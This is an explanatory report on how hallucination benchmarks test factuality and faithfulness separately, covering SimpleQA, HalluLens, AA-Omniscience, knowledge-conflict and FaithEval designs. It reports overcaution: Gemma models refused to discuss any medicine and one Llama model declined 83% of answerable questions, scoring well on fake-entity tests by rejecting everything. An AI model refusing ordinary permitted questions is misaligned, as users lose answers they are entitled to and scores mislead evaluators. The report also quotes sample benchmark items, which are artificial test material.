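# How benchmark tasks are designed to detect hallucination: testing factuality and faithfulness separately

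## What are factuality and faithfulness, and why must a test tell them apart?

A language model writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, and it can produce fluent sentences that nothing supports. Researchers call such output a hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word to computer vision, where it had a more positive sense and referred to sharpening images and filling in their missing parts. In machine translation, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination was at first a translation with no connection to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then used the word for summaries that added information not in the article. As models became able to answer questions without an article, the term widened to include false statements about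 the world.

The word "hallucination" now covers failures of both factuality and faithfulness, which differ in the evidence used to check the output. An output is factual if it agrees with the facts of the world. It is faithful if it agrees with the source, meaning the document or passage supplied in the prompt, whether or not that source is true.

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks (sets of test items with a rule for scoring them) differ, puts this formally. It takes an input x, an output y and the evidence E, which can be the supplied source, documents fetched by a search step, or world knowledge at a time t. The applicable E can support a statement, contradict it or leave it undetermined. World knowledge needs a time t because facts change. For example, the right answer to "Where did the latest Summer Olympics take place?" changed in 2024.

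### One document, four outcomes

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, illustrates the difference between factuality and faithfulness with a deliberately absurd document, which says that the most recent Summer Olympics took place on Mars in 2024. A user asks where the 2024 Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true, but it is still a hallucination because the user asked what the document says. This example fills one cell of a two-by-two table of factuality and faithfulness, and the same document can illustrate the other three.

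| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the document** | "The most recent Summer Olympics was in 2024." | "The 2024 Games took place on Mars." |
| **Unfaithful to the document** | "The 2024 Games took place in Paris." | "The 2024 Games took place in Cape Town." |

If the document said Paris instead of Mars, a model that read it would answer Paris, and so would a model that ignored it and answered from memory. Both would get full marks, so we could not tell them apart by their scores. A faithfulness test therefore needs sources containing information the model could not have supplied from memory, because it is either false or new. Factuality tests have a related problem when the prompt includes a good source, because the model may have taken the right answer from the source rather than from memory.

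Real summarization systems also produce output that is true but unfaithful. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, took 500 BBC articles and one-sentence summaries of them by four systems of the time. Three annotators read each summary and marked any words that the article did not support; a summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked at least one word in common. The best system, BERTS2S, wrote a faithful summary for 26.9% of the articles. Annotators then checked the unfaithful summaries using Wikipedia and Google, and for a further 7.8% of the articles all three agreed that the summary was true.

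The journalists' summaries did worse on faithfulness than BERTS2S, with 76.9% containing something the article did not support. This happened because each summary was the article's introductory sentence, separated from the body, and often included facts that the body never repeated. Maynez and colleagues presumed these facts were true and did not check them. If they were right, a strict faithfulness test would fail about three quarters of these BBC summaries even though the unsupported facts are true.

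How often unsupported material is also false depends on how much the model knows. In the same study, more than 90% of what the systems added to the article was false as well as unsupported, so a single check would nearly have been enough. But 6.6% of the additions by BERTS2S, which had trained on a large body of general text before it learned to summarise, were true, compared with 2.2% for PTGEN, an older design without that training. Both figures are small and both systems are long obsolete. Current models have trained on far more text, so presumably a much larger share of what they add to a source is true, and a test that treats "unsupported" as "false" is wrong more often.

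The two failures also affect people with different needs. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a witness statement needs to know what the witness said, even where the witness was mistaken, while a patient who asks about a dose needs the correct answer. The fixes differ as well. Bang and colleagues point out that a model can hallucinate less by declining to answer when it is unsure, which adds nothing to its knowledge, while giving it documents to look things up in can make its answers more factual. If a developer reports 40% fewer hallucinations, to borrow a figure from Liu and colleagues, readers learn little unless the developer also says which kind.

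### The competing vocabularies

Unfortunately the literature has several sets of names for all this, and they clash.

The terms *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucination come from summarisation research. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination garbles material that is in the document, and an extrinsic one adds material that is not. Ji and colleagues gave stricter definitions, in which intrinsic output contradicts the source and extrinsic output is neither supported nor contradicted by it. If an article reports that the American regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 is an intrinsic hallucination. If an article on COVID-19 vaccines never mentions China, a summary that adds that China has already started clinical trials is an extrinsic one, and it may well be correct. Both terms describe how the output relates to the source, not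 whether it is true. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) notes that "extrinsic to the source" and "factually incorrect" are not synonymous.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, found these terms too narrow for general-purpose assistants, whose errors mostly concern facts. They proposed *factuality hallucination* and *faithfulness hallucination*. Factuality hallucination covers contradicting known facts, such as claiming that Edison developed the first practical telephone, and making things up, such as claiming that the construction of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence. Faithfulness hallucination covers departures from a supplied text, the user's instructions or the model's own reasoning. They count it as a faithfulness hallucination when a model asked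 to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish replies that the capital is Paris, or when a model correctly reduces 2x + 3 = 11 to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) still sorts its test items by this scheme. But the scheme's sense of faithfulness is so broad that the word's meaning can shift between benchmarks. In *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark whose only context is the role and the question in the prompt, a faithfulness hallucination is an answer that misinterprets the question. The meaning of "factual hallucination" also varies. Maynez and colleagues use it for an unsupported statement that happens to be true, while *HalluScore* uses it for a statement that contradicts the facts.

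### Should the training data be the yardstick?

Bang and colleagues propose separating factuality from the concept of hallucination. They keep "intrinsic" for output inconsistent with the prompt, and redefine extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's *training data*. Suppose a model whose training data stop in September 2023 is asked, late in 2024, about the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo, 2021. The answer is wrong because the model is out of date, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination, since it contradicts neither the prompt nor the training data.

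This definition is useful because it separates two failures that need different fixes. An out-of-date model needs fresh information, while a model that invents things needs to recognise where its knowledge ends, and a score that combines the two failures is little help in fixing either. The definition also means that a benchmark's makers don't have to decide who is right when experts disagree, because a statement passes as long as the training data contain support for it.

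Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use proxies. They generate some questions from Wikipedia pages, assuming that most advanced models were trained on Wikipedia, and others about invented things, which no training data should cover. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition but loosens it to knowledge that a model is "expected" to have met in training, and openly uses Wikipedia as a proxy. However, a test that compares answers with a Wikipedia page is a factuality test with one encyclopedia as its reference. Such tests do not check answers against the training data, but they keep a useful rule from the proposal: questions should cover things that the model either had a fair chance to learn or could not have learned at all.

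Even if the training data were available, the definition would have some odd results. The web contains many popular myths, so a model that repeats one has support in its training data and is not hallucinating under this definition. Bang and colleagues accept this and therefore class TruthfulQA, a set of questions that draw out common human falsehoods, as a factuality test. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey that also measures output against training data, goes further and counts a correct statement as a hallucination if no training example supports it. Under that rule, a model that combined several examples to work out something new and true would be hallucinating. The proposal has not settled usage either. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) describes extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with "training data or reality", which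 combines the two standards that Bang and colleagues had separated.

From here on, hallucination means output unsupported by the evidence it should rest on, and each benchmark's makers must specify that evidence. Factuality means agreement with the facts of the world, and faithfulness means agreement with the supplied source. Misread instructions and algebra mistakes don't count as hallucination. This report uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" only for benchmarks whose makers use those terms. The Tokyo answer is a factuality failure under these definitions, though a fair-minded test-maker might avoid asking the question.

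### The parts of a task

A test-maker specifies what counts as evidence, among other things, through six parts of the task. The table shows these parts for two versions of the Olympics question. In the grounded version, the answer must come from a supplied source. In the closed-book version, the model must answer from what it learned in training, without a source or search.

| Part | Grounded version | Closed-book version |
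|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The Mars document, then "According to the document, where did the 2024 Summer Olympics take place?" | "Where did the 2024 Summer Olympics take place?" |
| Permitted evidence | The document only | What the model learned in training |
| Response format | Free answer (the model writes it itself), one place name | The same |
| Reference answer (what the makers hold to be correct) | Mars | Paris |
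| Labelling rule | Any other place counts as hallucinated | The same |
| Metric | Share of answers labelled as hallucinated | The same |

A model that answers "Paris" to both has hallucinated once, although only the evidence and the reference answer differ between them.

Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on whether the question includes the phrase "according to the document". Liu and colleagues describe a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then asked only where Holmes lives. It replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might mark that as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might accept it as true. Liu and colleagues propose that every benchmark state a *conflict policy*, a rule for which evidence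 takes precedence when two pieces disagree. If the makers have such a policy but leave it out of the prompt, the test partly measures how well a model guesses their intentions.

A test's score also depends on the unit it labels and the metric it uses. Belikova and Rykov scored the same prediction of where an error lay in a text against labels on characters, words, named entities and whole sentences, using the usual metric for each. The scores ranged from 0.27 to 1.00.

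### Testing a model and testing a detector

That last example concerned a *detector*, a program that looks for hallucinations in existing text. Papers use "hallucination benchmark" for both tests of detectors and tests of models, which are different experiments. In a model test, the experimenters send prompts to a model, collect its answers and count the hallucinations. In a detector test, the answers already have labels, and the detector has to predict them. The detector may be a statistical formula or a judge model, which is a language model used to grade another model's output.

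Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty estimators as hallucination detectors. These methods turn signs of a model's uncertainty, such as low probabilities for its own words, into a score. For faithfulness, they used RAGTruth, a collection of answers by six models in which human annotators had marked every passage that conflicted with the source or lacked support in it. Because those labels applied only to the existing answers, they fed these answers back through three of the models that had written them to recover the probabilities. For the rest of the study, they took prompts from HalluLens, collected new answers and had a judge model label them. Counting the hallucinations in these new answers would have tested the models rather than the detectors.

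Belikova and Rykov write the score of a detector *d* on a benchmark *B* as

S(d; B) = E[μ(ℓ̂, ℓ)]

To score a detector, we use the metric μ to compare its label ℓ̂ with the benchmark's label ℓ for each item drawn from the benchmark, then average the results. The score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, and particularly on where the benchmark's answers came from. RAGTruth uses natural answers, which models produced while doing an ordinary task. PsiloQA withheld the passage that a model needed for its answer, which makes invention more likely. HADES created errors by altering existing text. A detector can do well on errors created this way by picking up traces of the alteration, and then miss the ones that models make on their own. A detector's score also doesn't measure how often models hallucinate, because whoever assembled the benchmark could choose its mix of good and bad answers.

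## How is a task built to test what a model knows without a source?

A useful closed-book question has one right answer that will never change, and is hard enough that some models get it wrong. The question about the 2024 Summer Olympics has one such answer. Replacing "2024" with "latest" would make the answer out of date in 2028, and asking who won a medal there would allow hundreds of right answers. The original question is still of little use for testing a current model, because nearly every model would get it right.

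A good closed-book question needs one indisputable answer that stays the same over time, wording specific enough to make sense without context, and enough difficulty that some models fail. Difficulty conflicts with the other requirements because hard questions tend to concern obscure facts, and few sources cover those facts well enough to settle the answer.

### SimpleQA: questions written by hand

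*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI. Human annotators wrote the questions and had to make the scope of each answer explicit. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two right answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so annotators had to ask "which city" or "which company". A question about Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name a season, because the answer could change with each new season. Wei and colleagues found phrases such as "as of 2023" contrived, so they didn't let annotators add them to questions whose answers might change. They also required every question to be answerable by the end of 2023, so that the test would be fair to all models with training data up to that date.

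To keep the questions hard, annotators checked four OpenAI models' answers to each draft question and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4. This method, called adversarial selection, can produce questions that are hard only for the models used to select them. Wei and colleagues therefore also tested Anthropic's Claude models, which had not been used in the selection. The best Claude model answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, although it declined to answer 35% of them.

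A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first annotator's answer. Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed, or if the second annotator thought the answer was disputable or might change. The two annotators' sources also had to come from at least two websites.

To estimate how many bad questions remained, a third annotator answered 1,000 of them, and 56 of these answers did not match the reference answer. The automatic grader was wrong in 15 of these cases, and in another 13 the third annotator had answered incompletely or misread a source. The other 28 questions were faulty, so Wei and colleagues put the error rate at about 3%. One faulty question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, but Wikipedia and history.com give different dates.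 Another asked what year the Pacific National Exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the car was displayed there in both 2014 and 2015.

### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

Checking questions one at a time can't reveal problems with the set as a whole. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's revision of the benchmark, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that 119 of the SimpleQA questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. Each may be a good question, but together they make up 2.7% of the score. Haas and colleagues blame the annotators' incentives. An annotator who has to write questions that GPT-4 gets wrong, and finds a kind that works, can write dozens more. Dates were also overrepresented, at about a third of all answers.

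Haas and colleagues cut the set to 1,000 questions in these steps:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep only one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove questions with very similar meanings | 2,871 |
| Remove questions with very similar wording | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content | 1,855 |
| Balance the types of answer and the topics | 1,218 |
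| Correct or remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,117 |
| Remove numerical questions whose sources differ from the reference answer by more than 5% | 1,073 |
| Remove the easiest remaining questions | 1,000 |

Most of the cuts were unrelated to wrong reference answers. One step, for example, removed 809 questions from restricted websites to respect publishers' wishes. Only the two steps that dealt with ambiguity and conflicting sources targeted wrong reference answers, and they removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%.

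That is four times OpenAI's estimate of 3%. Haas and colleagues used different criteria, which may explain part of the gap, and adversarial selection probably explains some of it too. When choosing between similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. A question with a wrong reference answer looks hard because models that answer it correctly are marked wrong. Anyone who keeps the questions that good models fail will therefore also keep faulty ones, and has to check the reference answers again after the selection.

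Haas and colleagues also changed which numerical answers count as correct. OpenAI's grader had required a number to match the reference answer to the last significant figure, so a model that gave 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 was marked wrong because the reference answer was 8,282. The new reference answers include an acceptable range, here 8,199 to 8,365. On the same 1,073 questions, this change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 56.5% to 58.4%. The F1 score combines how often a model is right overall with how often it is right when it answers. But a range can be too wide for its question. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and an answer that is off by 100,000 now passes.

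Cleaning up a test makes it easier, and removing the easiest questions makes it harder. These effects nearly cancelled out for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 55.1% on the original test and 55.6% on the final version. Only GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored significantly lower on the final version, by 3.5 to 4.4 points. GPT-4o was one of the three models used to filter questions by difficulty, and the two Claude models are closely related to another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model used to select hard questions will tend to score lower on them, so it's a poor choice for comparison with models that weren't used.

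None of these repairs ensures that anyone would want to know the answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes how FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of a larger suite, started with questions that reflect the interests of many users and filtered them for difficulty by adversarial selection. Wikipedia had to support every answer, so that a model had probably seen the fact in training. Questions could ask about facts that change over time if they specified the date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?"

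All of these tests depend on switching off web search. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools enabled answer nearly every question in SimpleQA Verified correctly, so the test no longer measures what they can answer without a source.

### PreciseWikiQA: difficulty from popularity

HalluLens, the benchmark that supplied the Mars document, also includes a closed-book task called PreciseWikiQA. Bang and colleagues have a language model write its questions from Wikipedia pages, without human question-writers or adversarial selection, so they can generate a fresh set for each evaluation. They control difficulty by choosing better-known or more obscure subjects. The band Maroon 5 appears all over the web, while *Nesomys narindaensis*, an extinct rodent from Madagascar, hardly appears at all, and models know much less about the rodent.

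To estimate how well known a page's subject is, Bang and colleagues use the page's harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach it by following links. For a page *p*, it is

H(p) = Σ 1/d(q, p)

where d(q, p) is the smallest number of links that lead from another page *q* to *p*, and the sum runs over all other pages. If three pages link directly to *p* and four more are two links away, they contribute 3 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 5. Pages that can't reach *p* contribute nothing. Bang and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that a topic appears often in training data.

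They build the test as follows:

1. They start with 44,754 Wikipedia pages that carry a "good quality" mark, in a collection from September 2023.
2. They sort the pages by harmonic centrality into ten bins, from hardest to easiest, and draw 500 pages at random from each, which gives 5,000 pages.
3. They split each page into sections and pick one section at random.
4. They give the section to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, and ask it for an objective question with a single short answer that the section contains.
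5. In a separate prompt, they give the model the question and the section, and ask it either to answer or to reply "unanswerable". If the question is unanswerable, they go back and generate another. They also discard questions whose answers run to more than ten words.

The model answers in a separate step, so a question too vague to answer from the section may fail at that step. The resulting questions include "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" and "Who played flute on 'Living in the Material World'?"

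Human annotators checked 250 question-and-answer pairs and found 97.2% of the reference answers correct. However, they judged each answer only against the Wikipedia text, so an answer that passed is factual only if Wikipedia is right. Unlike SimpleQA, the procedure has no second annotator who looks for other sources. Suppose a section says that Lennon's Rolls-Royce was on show in 2014 but omits that it was also on show in 2015. The model writing the questions could ask which year the car was on show, give "2014" as the answer and pass every check. A tested model that answered "2015" would then be marked wrong.

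Popularity predicts difficulty on average, since all 13 models that Bang and colleagues tested gave more right answers as the subjects became better known. But it's only a rough guide to the difficulty of any single question, because even a well-known page contains obscure details. For example, one question asks what rank the film *Honeyland* received in an IndieWire survey of over 300 critics, which many people who have seen the film wouldn't know.

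Unlike adversarial selection, choosing questions by the popularity of their subjects doesn't discard questions because particular models answer them correctly. It also allows separate results for famous and obscure subjects. PreciseWikiQA still isn't independent of the models it ranks, because Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which writes the questions and rejects the unanswerable ones, is also one of the 13 models tested. Popularity also can't guarantee a hard test. If models become good at obscure facts, PreciseWikiQA becomes easy, whereas SimpleQA could have kept rejecting draft questions until it had ones that some model got wrong. Popularity also fails to predict difficulty when a common belief about a subject is false, which is why TruthfulQA's questions can be hard even though their subjects are familiar.

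### NonExistentRefusal: questions with no answer

A closed-book test can also ask about things that don't exist. The model can't have learned facts about such a thing, so any description it gives is made up. As long as the thing really doesn't exist, testers don't have to wonder whether the training data covered the answer.

Bang and colleagues built two such sets for HalluLens, together called NonExistentRefusal. For one of them, MixedEntities, they recombined parts of real animal, plant, bacteria and medicine names to make new ones like *Penapis lusitanica*. They checked the species against a taxonomic database with over 145,000 records and the medicines against a list of 250,000 products, and discarded any matches. This gave 2,000 names in each of the four categories.

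Bang and colleagues built GeneratedEntities by asking language models to invent shops, historical events and product brands. One is Storyhouse, supposedly a bookshop in Hong Kong. The choice of model affected the results. Mistral Nemo, for example, accepted fewer of its own inventions than of other models'. The researchers therefore rotated three models, with two proposing names and the third combining them. They then searched the web for each name and kept only those without a match. The final set has 1,950 names.

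Both checks can miss real names. Biologists have described well over a million species, so a recombined Latin name could belong to a real one that the database lacks. A lack of search results is even weaker evidence, because small shops often have no website and someone could later open a Storyhouse in Hong Kong. A few accidental matches among thousands of names would barely change a model's score, but they would make any single apparent hallucination worth rechecking.

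Bang and colleagues put each name into one of ten question templates, such as "Can you describe the {type} known as {name}?", and had a judge model decide whether the answer treated the thing as real. The judge's decisions matched those of humans on about 95% of 440 answers. All 13 models accepted recombined names more often than invented shops, events and brands. Bang and colleagues state the opposite in their discussion, but their table shows otherwise. GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the recombined names and 18.7% of the others. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which accepted the fewest, still accepted 11.5% and 2.3%.

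Species names account for most of the gap. GPT-4o accepted 91.4% of the fake bacteria but only 21.8% of the fake medicines. This is probably because a model that recognises half of a Latin name can guess what the species is, while a bookshop's name gives it much less to go on. Claude described the non-existent *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant native to Mexico and added that this was all it could confidently provide.

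A model can get a low score on this test without being able to tell real things from invented ones. Google's Gemma models scored a perfect 0% on fake medicines because they refused to discuss any medicine, real or not. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accepted only 13% of the non-existent things on average, but it also declined 83% of the answerable questions in PreciseWikiQA. A test with invented names needs a matching set of equally obscure real ones, or a model can pass by rejecting everything unfamiliar.

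### AA-Omniscience: professional knowledge

Founding dates and flute players are convenient for testing, but mistakes about them rarely do much harm. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, tests facts that people need at work. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. It is a factuality test because it checks answers against authoritative publications, not against a model's likely training data as Bang and colleagues do.

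An automated agent writes the questions from these publications, using the most recent version where it can, then filters and revises them. People review the results. The rules resemble SimpleQA's in that each question must have one short, exact answer and contain all the context it needs, down to software version numbers. Only an expert should know the answer, and Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough.

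Another rule addresses questions about the source document itself, which a model easily ends up writing when it generates questions from one. One draft question was "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?", which nobody could answer without seeing the example. The agent revised it to ask which type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop, a fact about the language that a programmer could know. It deleted a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because no rewording would make that worth knowing. It also narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which has many answers, by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues make an exception for subjects like law, where knowing a particular section of a statute is part of the expertise.

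Recent sources give an advantage to models with recent training data. Jackson and colleagues consider this fair because users benefit from up-to-date knowledge, and they report that fewer than 2% of the questions could not be answered before 2025. Wei and colleagues had instead set a cut-off date. A cut-off is useful for comparing how well models retain what they were trained on, but recent questions are more useful to a customer choosing a model today.

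When the benchmark came out, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. Models were prompted to answer only if they were confident, yet Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. By the time of GPT-5.5, the best accuracy on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard had reached 57%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the first version and the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 46, behind Gemini 4 Carbon's 54 and Claude Opus 5.5's 48. This implies that Claude Fable 5.1 answers about 22% of the questions incorrectly.

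### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

A model that gives a wrong answer on any of these tests may have learned the fact but failed to recall it, much as a person can know something and not think of it when it matters. A benchmark with only one question about each fact can't distinguish this failure from a gap in what the model learned.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked about the same fact in more than one way. They took Wikipedia-linked profiles of scientists, found pairs with very similar careers, and had a model write a description that fits both people apart from one decisive fact. The tested model is given both names and the description and has to choose the person who matches. For example, the candidates might be Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the description might be of a physicist who made major contributions to modern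 physics but did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but a model may connect "special relativity" with Einstein and overlook the "not".

Each of the 2,925 questions comes with two *probes*, separate closed-book questions about the decisive fact, one for the wrong scientist and one for the right one. If a model answers both probes correctly but still chooses the wrong scientist, it apparently had the knowledge and didn't use it.

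| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Both probes right, among all questions | Both probes right, among wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 76.3% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 86.3% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.5% | 97.1% | 78.1% |
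| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.2% | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 85.5% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 87.0% | 53.0% |

In six of the eight settings, more than half of the wrong choices came from models that had answered both probes correctly. Models that failed both probes accounted for at most 5.5% of the wrong choices. Missing knowledge still matters a lot. With low thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose wrongly 19% of the time when it had answered both probes correctly and 40% of the time when it hadn't. The Gemini results need some caution because Hu and colleagues used Gemini to write the questions.

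In a further test, Hu and colleagues put both scientists' full profiles in the prompt, and errors disappeared in six of the eight settings. This shows that the models can compare two people. It doesn't show whether they lacked the knowledge or failed to use it, since a profile helps in both cases, so the argument for unused knowledge depends on the probes. A correct probe answer is strong evidence that a model knows something, but not proof, because it can also be a lucky guess.

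Hu and colleagues suggest that common associations in the training data crowd out the rarer ones that a question requires. They model this as a competition between a shortcut *s* and the correct path *c*:

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ (π_s / π_c) × (r_s / r_c)

Here π is the frequency of each association in the training data, and r is the probability that a model following that association gives the corresponding answer. If the shortcut is ten times as frequent and the r values are equal, the wrong answer is about ten times as likely as the right one. This result assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, which is a strong assumption because the prompt contains the decisive fact. Hu and colleagues say that the assumption suits pairs that rarely appear together in training data, and that a model which has often seen the two together may avoid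 the error.

They couldn't measure the frequencies because the training data aren't public, but they tested a simpler idea, that models just pick the more famous scientist. The results contradict this, since models made fewer errors in every setting when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Errors were also rarer when either candidate was among the most famous 1%, which fits the finding from PreciseWikiQA that models do better on well-known subjects. If a shortcut is responsible, it must be a link between a particular person and a particular award, post or discovery.

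What a model appears to know depends partly on how much thinking it does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 699 wrong choices with low thinking and 182 with high thinking, although nobody had taught it any new facts in between. It also answered both probes correctly for 86% of the questions with high thinking, up from 76% with low thinking. So even a plain factual question with no trap measures what a model can recall with a given amount of thinking, and a closed-book score is hard to interpret unless the makers report that setting.

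## How is a task built to test whether a model keeps to the source it was given?

A closed-book test measures a model's knowledge, but in a grounded test that knowledge makes faithfulness harder to measure. A model that already knows the answer can ignore the source and still look faithful, as in the Olympics example.

TriviaQA, an older benchmark of trivia questions that come with Wikipedia articles, has this problem. In *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) tested several models on it with and without the articles. Scores barely fell without the articles, and at least one GPT model scored slightly higher. A good score on TriviaQA with the articles in the prompt is therefore little evidence that a model used them.

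Recent news makes a better source, but only until models train on it. In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo weekly news quizzes without any articles. The model did well on older quizzes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on those from about March 2023 onwards. A benchmark built on the older news would have tested this model's memory, even though the articles had been new to earlier models.

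Test-makers therefore choose or alter the source so that memory gives the wrong answer or none at all. There are four main ways to do this:

| What is unusual about the source | Example | Faithful answer |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the answer | A passage gives the shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled and who took public transport in 2015. Which group was larger in 2009? | Unknown |
| It contradicts itself | Two documents give different names for the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi*. What is the tiger called? | The documents conflict |
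| It contradicts common knowledge | A passage claims that wood is magnetic and floats for that reason. Why does a tree branch float? | Wood is magnetic |
| It describes invented people or events | An article reports a ransomware attack on the fictional Greenfield University. Which incident on October 15, 2023 showed the role of insiders in security breaches? | The attack on Greenfield University |

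A model that answers from memory gets the tiger and the branch wrong. Even if it knows the Dallas figures for 2009, giving them would be unfaithful to a passage that lacks them. It has nothing to remember about Greenfield University, so it can only find the answer in the article.

### Entity substitution

The simplest way to alter a source is to replace the answer with another name. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated this. They started with a question *q*, its answer *a* and a passage *c* containing the answer, and kept only items whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place. They then replaced every mention of *a* in the passage with a substitute *a′*, which became the new reference answer:

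(q, a, c) → (q, a′, c′)

One passage was changed from "The United States declared war on Germany" to "The United States declared war on Taiwan". When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

Longpre and colleagues only counted questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. For these they measured how often it now gave the original answer (p_o), the substitute (p_s) or something else, and calculated a *memorization ratio*:

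M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Suppose a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substitute to 50 and some other answer to 30. It gave the faithful answer half the time. Its memorization ratio is 20/70, or 29%, because the ratio leaves out the 30 other answers. Anyone using this metric needs to report the other answers too, since readers who see only the ratio might conclude that the model is faithful 71% of the time.

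Longpre and colleagues tested T5, a Google model from before the era of chatbots. After training on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, T5 rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and in up to 75% after training on news questions instead. Larger versions relied on memory more. On questions that T5 had trained on, or that shared an answer with one of them, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest version to at least 50% for the largest, which had nearly 200 times as many parameters.

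Part of what looks like unfaithfulness in these tests is sensitivity to small changes in the text rather than a conflict between the passage and the model's memory. As a control, Longpre and colleagues replaced some answers with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", and accepted either name as correct. T5 still gave a different answer at least 15% of the time.

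Mechanical replacement also produces some poor passages. Human graders found the intended answer 82% of the time in passages with a substitute of the same type, compared with 91% for the original passages. One altered passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", which is Spanish for "the crazy chicken". The passage offered little help, and the model answered "the oiled bird", which matches neither meaning.

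### FaithEval: missing, conflicting and false evidence

Language models can now rewrite a whole passage so that it supports a false answer. In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to create about 4,900 problems of three kinds, including the Dallas, tiger and tree-branch examples above.

For the *unanswerable* condition, Ming and colleagues took questions and passages from ten existing datasets and had GPT-4o remove the evidence for the answer. For the *inconsistent* condition, GPT-4o invented a different answer and rewrote the passage to support it. The prompt included both versions of the passage. The *counterfactual* condition used multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The researchers picked a wrong option at random, and GPT-4o wrote several paragraphs of evidence for it. The passage about magnetic wood, for example, cites centuries of observations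 and the practices of early Scandinavian shipbuilders.

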